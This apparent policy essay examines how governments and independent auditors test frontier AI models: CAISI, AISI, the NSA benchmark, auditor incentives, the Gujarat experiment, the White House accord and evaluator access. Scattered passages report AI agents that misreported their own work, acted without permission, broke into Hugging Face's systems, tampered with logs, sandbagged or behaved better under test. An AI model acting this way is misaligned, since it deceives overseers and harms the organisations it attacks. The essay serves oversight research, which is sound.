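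A day after the letter, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the document. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

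### CAISI's tests and the reports that stopped

CAISI, which predates the order, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give the government access to unreleased models. CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

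Outsiders have seen few of those evaluations. In September 2025, CAISI published one that compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI didn't need the company's consent to test them. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by the testers. A company choosing a model for its invoices agent would want to know this.

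The US government would also like this finding to be true, since it wants other countries to buy American AI. That motive doesn't make the finding wrong, but readers could allow for the motive only because CAISI had published the comparison and described its benchmarks.

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, citing several people familiar with the matter, and Hsiao relayed it in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). Later events support the account. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, stated as fact that the centre no longer publishes its research.

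Some public work continues. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale produced with the centre to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. A published benchmark is useful because other people can test models with it, but it doesn't include what the government found when it tested a model they are about to rent.

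CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST has filled in since. By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

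That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information, said three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

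Critics of the move fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the centre might gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen. A government tester can answer to the public in two ways. Elected politicians can control it, and citizens can see what it does. A unit that reports to the White House is arguably more accountable in the first sense than one deep inside a standards agency. But if the centre's reports are secret, voters can't judge whether the president is running it well, so political control does little to make it accountable.

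### Putting CAISI into law

Congress could make the centre harder to neglect. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress appropriated at most $10 million for 2026. The bill would also rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

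Obernolte thought his own figure was too low. He proposed $100 million a year and an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. Even if the bill authorised the money, Congress would still have to appropriate it each year.

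A statute would make the centre permanent and give it duties that a new administration couldn't simply drop. It would also bring back the reports, but only if Congress made publication one of those duties. Obernolte is separately working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would authorise the centre, set rules on frontier models and override many state AI laws. The centre's future could then depend on a much harder argument about the powers of the states.

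### What AISI does differently

The UK institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its researchers study whether AI can help people carry out cyberattacks, develop chemical and biological weapons or commit crimes such as fraud. They also study how well safeguards work and whether models might escape human control. The institute's remit is wider than that of the American order's classified benchmark, which covers only cyber capabilities.

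Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff. According to the ABC News story, CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies that AISI gets around $80 million a year, even though Britain has far fewer frontier developers to test.

AISI has no more legal power than CAISI. It is not a regulator and can't make a developer hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. It tests what companies agree to show it, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Ministers can also change its work without asking anyone. When they renamed it, they said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

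AISI's publications are the best evidence that a government can test models and report what it finds. AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its evaluations, so that others can use the same methods. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. More encouragingly, the time experts needed to find such a method rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

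In April 2026 AISI published results for Claude Mythos Preview, at the time Anthropic's strongest model. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of its ten attempts. AISI noted that the practice network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the result did not show that it could break into a well-defended company. For a security manager, this suggests that a model of this class could be dangerous to a small firm with weak defences, and that nobody had yet measured the danger to a bank with a good security team.

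AISI also makes mistakes, and it disclosed an incident in its tests in August 2026. But the British arrangement makes the government tester much more accountable to the public than the American one does. The difference is due to policy, since both institutes are small technical units inside a ministry with no power over developers, and CAISI was publishing evaluations until the administration reportedly told it to stop.

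### Acting on a result

The American order rules out licensing, but the US government restricted two companies' models in the same month. In mid-June, according to 高, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case.

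The US government, at least, has shown that it can act on a test result. But it did so before the framework existed, using powers unrelated to section 3, and it did not publish its criteria. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic's. They also asked for clear rules in place of shifting instructions.

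These powers make it hard to call the framework voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the arrangement amounts to "soft compliance", because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. A developer might therefore share a model early to avoid a worse surprise later. It might also share as little as possible, because what officials learn during the 30 days could lead them to block the release. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how actions like the one against Anthropic affect companies' compliance.

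Anthropic supports mandatory tests, independent evaluation and explicit legal authority for the government to stop the deployment of high-risk models, 高 reported. A company may prefer this to a voluntary scheme because a published rule with a known threshold is easier to plan around than a directive that arrives after launch.

The British government has not backed AISI with a comparable power. If AISI found that a model could take over hospital networks on request, it could tell the developer, warn ministers and publish its findings. The developer would still decide what to do, though it would probably listen, because ignoring such a public warning would be reckless and bad for business.

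Having no power to punish may help a tester. Companies show AISI unreleased models partly because AISI can't ban them. So while someone in government should have the authority to act, under published rules, it need not be the people who run the tests.

### How much has to be secret

The order classifies the benchmark without giving a reason, and the White House has offered little public explanation since. But an intelligence agency would have understandable reasons for wanting secrecy. Publishing a test that imitates a particular foreign hacking group's methods would show the group what the NSA knows about it, and publishing one that uses an unpatched software flaw would reveal the flaw to criminals. Developers could also train a model on published tasks.

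Classified knowledge can improve a test of attack skill. The NSA is well placed to notice if a model does well at textbook exercises but badly at the techniques that real intruders prefer, or the reverse. But very large companies have such knowledge too, as Gekker and colleagues noted. Testing whether an agent will pay a forged invoice mainly requires knowledge of the company's suppliers, approval rules and bank connection, and the NSA has no special insight into those.

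The reasons for secrecy apply to some parts of an evaluation much more than to others. They are strong for the test tasks, and every good tester keeps some of these private. NIST is open about doing so. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the programme. A tester can keep its tasks private and still publish its grading criteria, just as a driving examiner can withhold the route while the list of faults that fail a learner is public.

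There is also some reason to keep the threshold secret, though the case is weaker. A developer that knew the exact threshold might tune a model to score just below it, and a foreign government would learn which level of skill worries the United States. But the order allows developers to ask whether a model is covered, so a large company that asks about several models a year will soon have a fair idea of the threshold that a newcomer lacks.

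The government has no obvious security reason to hide the procedure. A developer needs to know which agency receives the model, who may use it, what happens to the data afterwards, how to dispute a result, and how the government chooses trusted partners. None of this would help a foreign intelligence service much. The White House says the framework is not classified, so officials can't claim that the law on classified information prevents its release. They may have other grounds, such as commercial confidentiality, but they could redact a company's trade secrets from a document that mostly describes how the government will behave.

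The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. Someone who broke into them might learn about several companies' unreleased models at once.

### An outside check on the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order lets the NSA both set the standard and judge models against it. It argues that doing both without outside validation makes the framework less credible, because nobody with the necessary expertise is in a position to catch errors.

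Such errors can happen without bad faith. If a classified benchmark had a fault like the open internet connection in Anthropic's exercises with Irregular, the NSA would have to find it alone. The agency might also set the threshold so high that dangerous models fall below it, or so low that it spends its 30 days on harmless ones, and outsiders could not tell.

The Federation would remedy this by bringing in federally funded research and development centres. Contractors run these laboratories and the government pays for them, to do work that neither federal agencies nor private companies can do well alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), each must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. That relationship is supposed to help the centre recruit and keep experts, learn what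 the agency needs and give objective advice.

The Federation wants the Department of Defense to designate some of these centres as third-party assessors. It names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The centres would assess the models and federal agencies would still make the final decision, an arrangement based on FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services.

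This is a good answer to the worry that developers will influence the assessor, but a weaker one to the Federation's own objection, which is about the NSA. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so the department would be choosing and paying the laboratory that checks one of its own agencies. The Congressional Research Service describes these centres as dependent on federal support, and a laboratory that hopes to keep its sponsor for another 20 years may hesitate to report that the sponsor's threshold makes no sense. The close working relationships that the Federation counts as an advantage would make the assessor quicker and better informed, but probably also less willing to criticise its sponsor.

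The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends a new centre of this type at the Commerce Department, to measure and evaluate AI models and develop benchmarks for international standards. The centre could compete with industry for staff, which ordinary government offices struggle to do. A laboratory with security-cleared staff and a budget from Commerce would also have less to lose by criticising the NSA. But it doesn't exist yet, and the four defence laboratories could start much sooner.

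Time is also a difficulty, because the government gets a model for 30 days at most. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would need time and resources, but argues that the existing contracts and facilities make this manageable. Yet if a laboratory used two weeks of the 30 days to repeat the NSA's work, both would have to rush. It would make more sense for the laboratory to examine the benchmark before any model arrives. It could check that the practice networks are sealed, that the scoring counts what it should, and that a skilled human attacker can complete the tasks. Once a model arrives, the laboratory could then repeat only a small sample of the tests.

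The laboratory's full report would have to stay classified, but the laboratory could publish a short statement, such as "We examined the benchmark, found two faults, and the NSA has corrected them." This would reveal no secrets, and outsiders would learn more from it than they have learned about the classified benchmark so far.

The Federation's other recommendation requires no secret information. NIST would consult the heads of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. At the moment, a community bank that wants early access to a powerful model to look for holes in its payment system cannot find out whether it qualifies.

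## Independence: who pays, chooses and publishes

A laboratory that depends on the Department of Defense for its budget may hesitate to criticise the NSA, and a testing firm that depends on AI developers for its fees may hesitate to fail their models. The second worry motivates most calls for independent evaluation. It is a good reason to involve outsiders, but not to dismiss what developers find when they test their own systems, because some faults are much easier to find from the inside.

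### What developers do well

Suppose the developer of the model behind the invoices agent is preparing a new version. Its staff can test that version during training, long before an outside firm has signed a contract. They know what has changed, have the old version's scores for comparison, and can fix a fault in the morning and rerun the test that afternoon.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which speaks for developers, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems so well. It expects outsiders to be particularly helpful where a developer lacks data or expertise, for example on classified subjects. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, doesn't share the developers' stake in the answer, but its *Independent Evaluations* (2024) also treats self-assessment as valuable, partly because a company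 has access to the relevant material. It describes self-assessment as a common starting point for independent work.

In September 2026, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns during testing. The company had meant to launch it within days or weeks, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It would also proceed without asking the user's permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. An invoices agent with both faults might split a $12,000 bill to avoid the signature rule and then report that a manager had signed.

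This is fairly strong evidence that internal testing can work. The staff found faults that matter to users, and managers gave up a product that was almost ready. A company is also more credible when it reports bad news about itself.

Even so, the public had to take the decision on trust. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained it to journalists, and Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports the company's verdict. Outsiders could not check what the bar was, whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the scores, how often the model had deceived its testers, or whether models already on sale would have passed. They also could not see what OpenAI did with the model internally, although Jain said that development had to be safe inside the company too.

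The public also sees an unrepresentative sample of internal tests, because it hears about tests that stop a release but seldom about warnings that managers overrule. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a less flattering case, which The New York Times reported a day after OpenAI confirmed its decision. Executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company, and some months later its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. In both cases people inside OpenAI saw a problem, but the managers, who have products to sell, responded differently. Developers therefore have a strong claim to run tests, but a much weaker one to decide alone what follows from the results or what the public learns about them.

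### Six parts of independence

Suppose the company that sells the invoices agent hires a testing firm and calls it independent. To know what that means, a buyer would have to find out who owns the firm, who pays it, who chose it, who set the scope of its work, who controls its report, and who might hire it next. A firm can be independent in some of these ways and not in others. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) also treats independence as a matter of degree.

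Ownership is the easiest part of independence to check. If the seller holds a large stake in the testing firm or controls its board, the firm is not much different from one of the seller's own departments. Payment is harder to check, because the terms matter as well as the source. A firm that gets its whole fee in advance has less to fear from an angry client than one that gets half only when the client accepts the report. A passing grade is not credible if the client offered a bonus for it.

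A seller that chooses its own tester can get a lenient evaluation without bribing anyone, by finding out which firm is the most lenient and hiring it. That firm may sincerely believe everything in its report.

Limiting what an evaluation covers can undermine it as much as money can. If the seller asks only for a test with forged invoices, the agent may pass, and the report won't mention that it splits bills. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake such limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. A narrow scope isn't always meant to mislead, however. The Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out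 in 2025 that an assessment against a defined standard is more likely than a broad but vague review to lead to specific actions, such as a repair or a refusal to let a product onto the market.

Whoever has editorial control decides whether anyone else learns about the bill-splitting. A contract may let the seller correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, or it may let the seller withhold the whole report. Desai imagines an evaluator who finds a serious vulnerability in a frontier model, and a developer who disputes the finding or tries to narrow the scope. She argues that the evaluator must be able to stand behind the evidence. That is much easier with a contractual right to publish it.

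A firm with a fixed fee and the right to publish may still lack independence because it wants next year's contract or sells other services to the same client. Desai gives the example of a firm that reviews safety controls it helped to design.

Even a non-profit that charges nothing may depend on a developer's goodwill to see the next model early. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a member of the research group Redwood said that Redwood mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't rely much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten the group's existence. An organisation that only tests unreleased models is in a much weaker position.

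### Auditor shopping

The choice of auditor matters even when every auditor is honest. Suppose the invoices agent is unsafe, and each auditor has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the seller hires one auditor, that is the agent's chance of a clean report. But suppose the seller may try up to three auditors, keep the failures private and show customers the first pass. If the auditors' errors are independent, the chance that all three catch the problem is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the agent has about a 49% chance of getting a pass. With five auditors, that chance rises to 67%.

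Customers can't see the failed attempts, so they will read the certificate as if it came from a single try. Suppose that half of all agents are unsafe, and that an auditor passes a safe agent 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If 200 agents have one audit each, 90 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones pass, so 18% of the certified agents are unsafe. If each agent gets up to three tries with equally accurate auditors, nearly all of the 100 safe agents pass, along with about 49 unsafe ones, so a third of the certified agents are unsafe.

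Real auditors' mistakes are probably not independent. If all three auditors test the agent with the same 500 forged bills, a second or third try adds little to the seller's chance of a pass, so shopping around helps less. But a seller that knows the auditors well doesn't need extra tries. Suppose one auditor passes unsafe agents half the time and the other two pass them 5% of the time. The average is still 20%, but a seller that goes straight to the lenient auditor has a 50% chance of a pass. There may then be no failed audit for a suspicious customer to find.

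Repeating an audit helps a seller only if the failures stay secret. A public register, in which the auditor and client record each audit before the work begins, would let customers notice a missing report. Clinical trial registers serve this purpose in medicine. If the seller had to publish all three reports, an unsafe agent would have less than a 1% chance of three passes. However, about 27% of safe agents would get at least one failing report. That seems tolerable as long as customers can read the reports and see where the auditors disagreed.

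But a register does little to stop a seller from going straight to a lenient auditor. To prevent that, someone other than the seller has to choose the auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes their two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to submit a private auditor's measurements to the state regulator every year. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

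The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories. They randomly selected about half of the factories for several changes at once and left the rest as before. At the selected factories, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent technical staff back to some of these factories to repeat a random sample of the measurements, which is known as a back-check. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

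Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully for the factories that hadn't chosen or paid them. So the reform did not succeed merely by attracting more honest people.

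Factories with the new audits also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). This modest average fall came mostly from the worst polluters. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator could order a factory to close and reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The researchers made all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or back-checks. A government that copied only the cheapest part might get weaker results.

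### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives should carry over to AI, since it depends on auditors wanting to keep their clients and not on anything specific to pollution. The need to protect their reputations, which defenders of client-paid auditing often cite, plainly wasn't enough to keep auditors honest in Gujarat, perhaps because clients preferred lenient auditors and the regulator seldom found out who was lying.

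Reputation might work better for ordinary AI agents. If a certified agent pays a forged bill, the customer loses money and has good reason to complain about the auditor. Reputation would probably work much less well for rare disasters, because an auditor could pass dangerous models for years before one caused visible harm.

Back-checks might be easier for AI than for factories. A factory's smoke varies from hour to hour, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, and a second team can send it the same forged bills. The model may not give the same answer twice, so the second team would compare failure rates over hundreds of trials. The developer would also have to preserve the safeguards and settings, and give the second team the same access the auditor had.

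AI evaluation differs from emissions auditing most in what there is to measure. A factory's emissions come in known units with a legal limit, and an honest auditor with ordinary equipment could have reported them correctly. An honest evaluator of AI may still miss an attack that nobody has thought of, or be misled by a model that behaves better when it detects a test. Paying testers from a central pool makes them more willing to report faults but no better at finding them. In the shopping example, an honest auditor still passes an unsafe agent one time in five.

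Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. This was realistic for hundreds of factories with the same few pollutants, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the outside teams able to test them are few and specialised. A fair lottery could still send biologists to test hacking skill, and their results would be useless. A developer could also reasonably object to giving an unreleased model to auditors it doesn't know.

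A lottery would meet both objections if it were limited to the two or three teams in each subject that are qualified and have already agreed to strict confidentiality. The developer still couldn't pick the most lenient team. Changing teams for each model would slow the testing, because a team that has tested four earlier models works faster on the fifth. The same team could therefore stay for several years, provided the developer had no say in whether it stayed.

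Companies that sell ordinary agents are much more like the factories. There could be thousands of them, and many could share the same tests for forged invoices or stolen passwords. Yet most of the debate over independence is about frontier developers, for whom Gujarat's method is hardest to copy.

The last difference is enforcement. The factories cut their pollution because accurate audit reports went to a regulator that could close them. If nobody has that power over an AI developer, an accurate audit may still inform customers and embarrass managers, but there is less reason to expect the developer to make its systems more secure.

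### The White House accord

Some of the largest American AI companies have promised to bring in outside auditors, on terms that leave most parts of independence open. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes from the accord, under which each company is to have four layers of control:

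1. Internal controls that monitor the model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what people intend) and ensure that it doesn't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the staff and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

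The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu).

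The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the White House then published. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

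Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She has a commercial interest, since she runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells such assessments, but she is right about the gap. The four layers don't stop a company from choosing the auditor it likes best, negotiating the fee and hiring a different firm the next year. She also worries that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers, which is a criticism of her own industry's fees.

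The audit's scope is a less obvious weakness. An auditor who checks whether controls are operating as intended, as the auditor for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does, judges the company against its own targets. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to catch nine in ten attempts by models to reach the internet during tests. If the monitor meets that target, the auditor can write a clean report even though one attempt in ten gets through.

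The White House's December summary sounds broader than the accord. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the summary as saying that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor whose contract used those words could ask whether nine in ten was good enough, which the accord's wording might not allow.

The order of the deadlines could also cause trouble, because companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor could help by pointing out that a draft standard is too vague to check, but it would later be reviewing the results of its own advice, one of the conflicts that Desai describes. Companies also have only 28 days to find an auditor, so many will probably hire firms they already know.

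The board committee is the best part of the accord. An auditor who reports to independent directors depends less on the managers whose work is being audited. Employees who run the controls can also go to the committee when a manager ignores their warnings, which would have been useful in the case The New York Times described. American law already makes a listed company's audit committee responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the financial auditor. The six companies could give their new committees the same powers over the AI auditor without waiting for Congress.

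However, directors answer to the company's owners, and none of the four layers gives customers or the public a right to see the auditor's report. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. This could happen if a company quoted the favourable parts of a report in its advertising or in court and withheld the rest.

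### The terms that evaluators want

Eleven days before the accord, a group of researchers and evaluators published much stricter terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA. The letter was a response to AI companies' calls for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but belong to an outside organisation.

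The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company and keep full editorial control. The company should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them voice their disagreements. Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings and the terms of their work. The company should not retaliate against them. It should give them the kind of access its own senior risk assessors have.

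Under the first condition, no frontier company may own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on what it finds. The developer may still pay a fixed fee. The rule on other business would exclude, for example, an accounting firm that earns much more from giving the developer tax advice than it would from testing models.

A company could ask for redactions before publication to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, but only for a limited time. Without that limit, a company could block publication by never finishing its review. Intellectual property seems the exception most open to abuse, since a developer might claim that an embarrassing test score reveals a trade secret. The letter also asks that evaluators be able to communicate with the company's board promptly and without filtering,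 which would give the accord's board committee more reliable information than a summary written by managers.

The signatories want evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report, so that they worry less about losing future business. They don't say where the money should come from. A three-year contract that the developer can't cancel would help until the third year, when the evaluator would start to think about renewal. A common fund would remove the worry for longer, but someone would have to run it, and developers that paid into it would want a say in how it was run.

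Embedded evaluators share an office with the staff they assess and may come to see things as the staff do, regardless of how their employer is paid. No contract removes this risk entirely, but using several organisations offers some protection, especially if they can publish their disagreements. The AI Evaluator Forum accepts that embedded evaluators should complement, not replace, broader access for independent researchers.

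The letter's signatories all signed in a personal capacity, but many work for organisations that could be hired as evaluators, such as Transluce, FAR.AI and METR. These organisations would benefit if every frontier company had to hire several evaluators. However, the conditions would also make them lose any consulting income from developers, and many other signatories are academics, who have less to gain.

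| Part of independence | Gujarat reform | White House accord | Evaluator Forum letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Private auditors, as before | "Independent", with no definition | No frontier company may own or govern the evaluator |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central pool, later tied to accuracy | Left to the company | No reward that depends on the findings |
| Selection | Random | Left to the company | Left to the company, which should use several evaluators |
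| Scope | Pollutants with legal limits | The company's own controls | Systems, serious incidents and company practices |
| Report | Goes to the regulator | Goes to a board committee | Public, after limited redaction |
| Future business | The factory has no say | Left to the company | No other significant business; funding that survives bad news |

The letter is stronger than the accord on almost every part, but both let the developer choose its evaluator. Using several evaluators reduces the risk of a lenient evaluation, unless the developer picks several lenient ones. The six companies that signed the accord could instead pay into a common fund and let a body outside the industry pick each company's evaluator at random from the qualified teams. Suppose one team in three passes unsafe models half the time and the others pass them 5% of the time. An unsafe model would have a 50% chance of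 a clean report if its developer chose the lenient team, and a 20% chance if the team were drawn at random.

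## Access: what an evaluator has to be able to see

An honest, well-paid testing firm assigned by lottery to the model behind the invoices agent may still miss the worst problems if it gets only an ordinary customer account. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so nobody with only a customer account could have tested it.

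### Six kinds of access

An evaluator with only public access can use the system as any customer can. It can check the claim that the invoices agent, as sold, rejects a particular set of forged bills, but not whether the underlying model can write a program that breaks into a bank, because a refusal could come from a filter that the developer has put in front of the model.

The firm can test that skill directly on a model without its safeguards. The developer switches off the filters and supplies a "helpful-only" version, which it hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. If skilled testers can't get a working attack out of this version, a criminal who tricks the filters probably can't either. The firm still doesn't know how well the filters work, or whether the model failed because it lacks the skill or because it underperformed on purpose.

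Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that visible reasoning, which many models write out before they answer, can help to tell these apart. Logs of an agent's actions can help in the same way. If the seller claims that its agent split the $12,000 bill by accident, the firm can look for any mention of the signature rule just before the split. But the firm can't assume that the record is complete. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents tried to tamper with logs during the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

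Model internals include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, the activations (numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and the weights. Researchers call access to inputs and outputs alone "black-box", full access "white-box" and anything in between "grey-box". With access to internals, the firm can build a detector to check whether the agent is lying when it reports that a manager signed. The firm can also train the model a little further to bring out a skill it doesn't normally show. Internals help much less in finding out whether the developer trained the model on the firm's own 500 forged bills.

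Training records show an evaluator where the data came from, the rules for filtering it and how the company used its computing power. They don't show who could copy the finished weights onto a USB stick.

To find that out, the firm needs access to company documents and staff. It can read the access rules and incident reports, then ask engineers whether people follow the rules. This lets it check a claim that only a few named people can reach the weights. But it can't establish that the company has disclosed all its models, because employees may not know about the undisclosed ones or may not want to reveal them.

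Any of these kinds of access is worth less if the evaluator has to hurry. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat those that failed.

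### When deeper access helps

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because black-box methods had proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny, and that secure facilities can make such access possible. But according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025.

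More access helps with some claims more than others, though. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how far into a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was.

In their first task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors. Counting how often an agent pays forged bills is a similar task, because the answer is an average over the agent's outputs. An evaluator who wants a better estimate probably needs to test the agent on more bills rather than see its activations.

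The second task involved a dishonest developer, who sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Goyal and colleagues scored auditors by how often they would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, no better than chance, and extra queries didn't help. Access to the internals raised the average to about 0.69. A developer's offer of more queries instead of internals would therefore be fair in the first task but nearly useless in the second.

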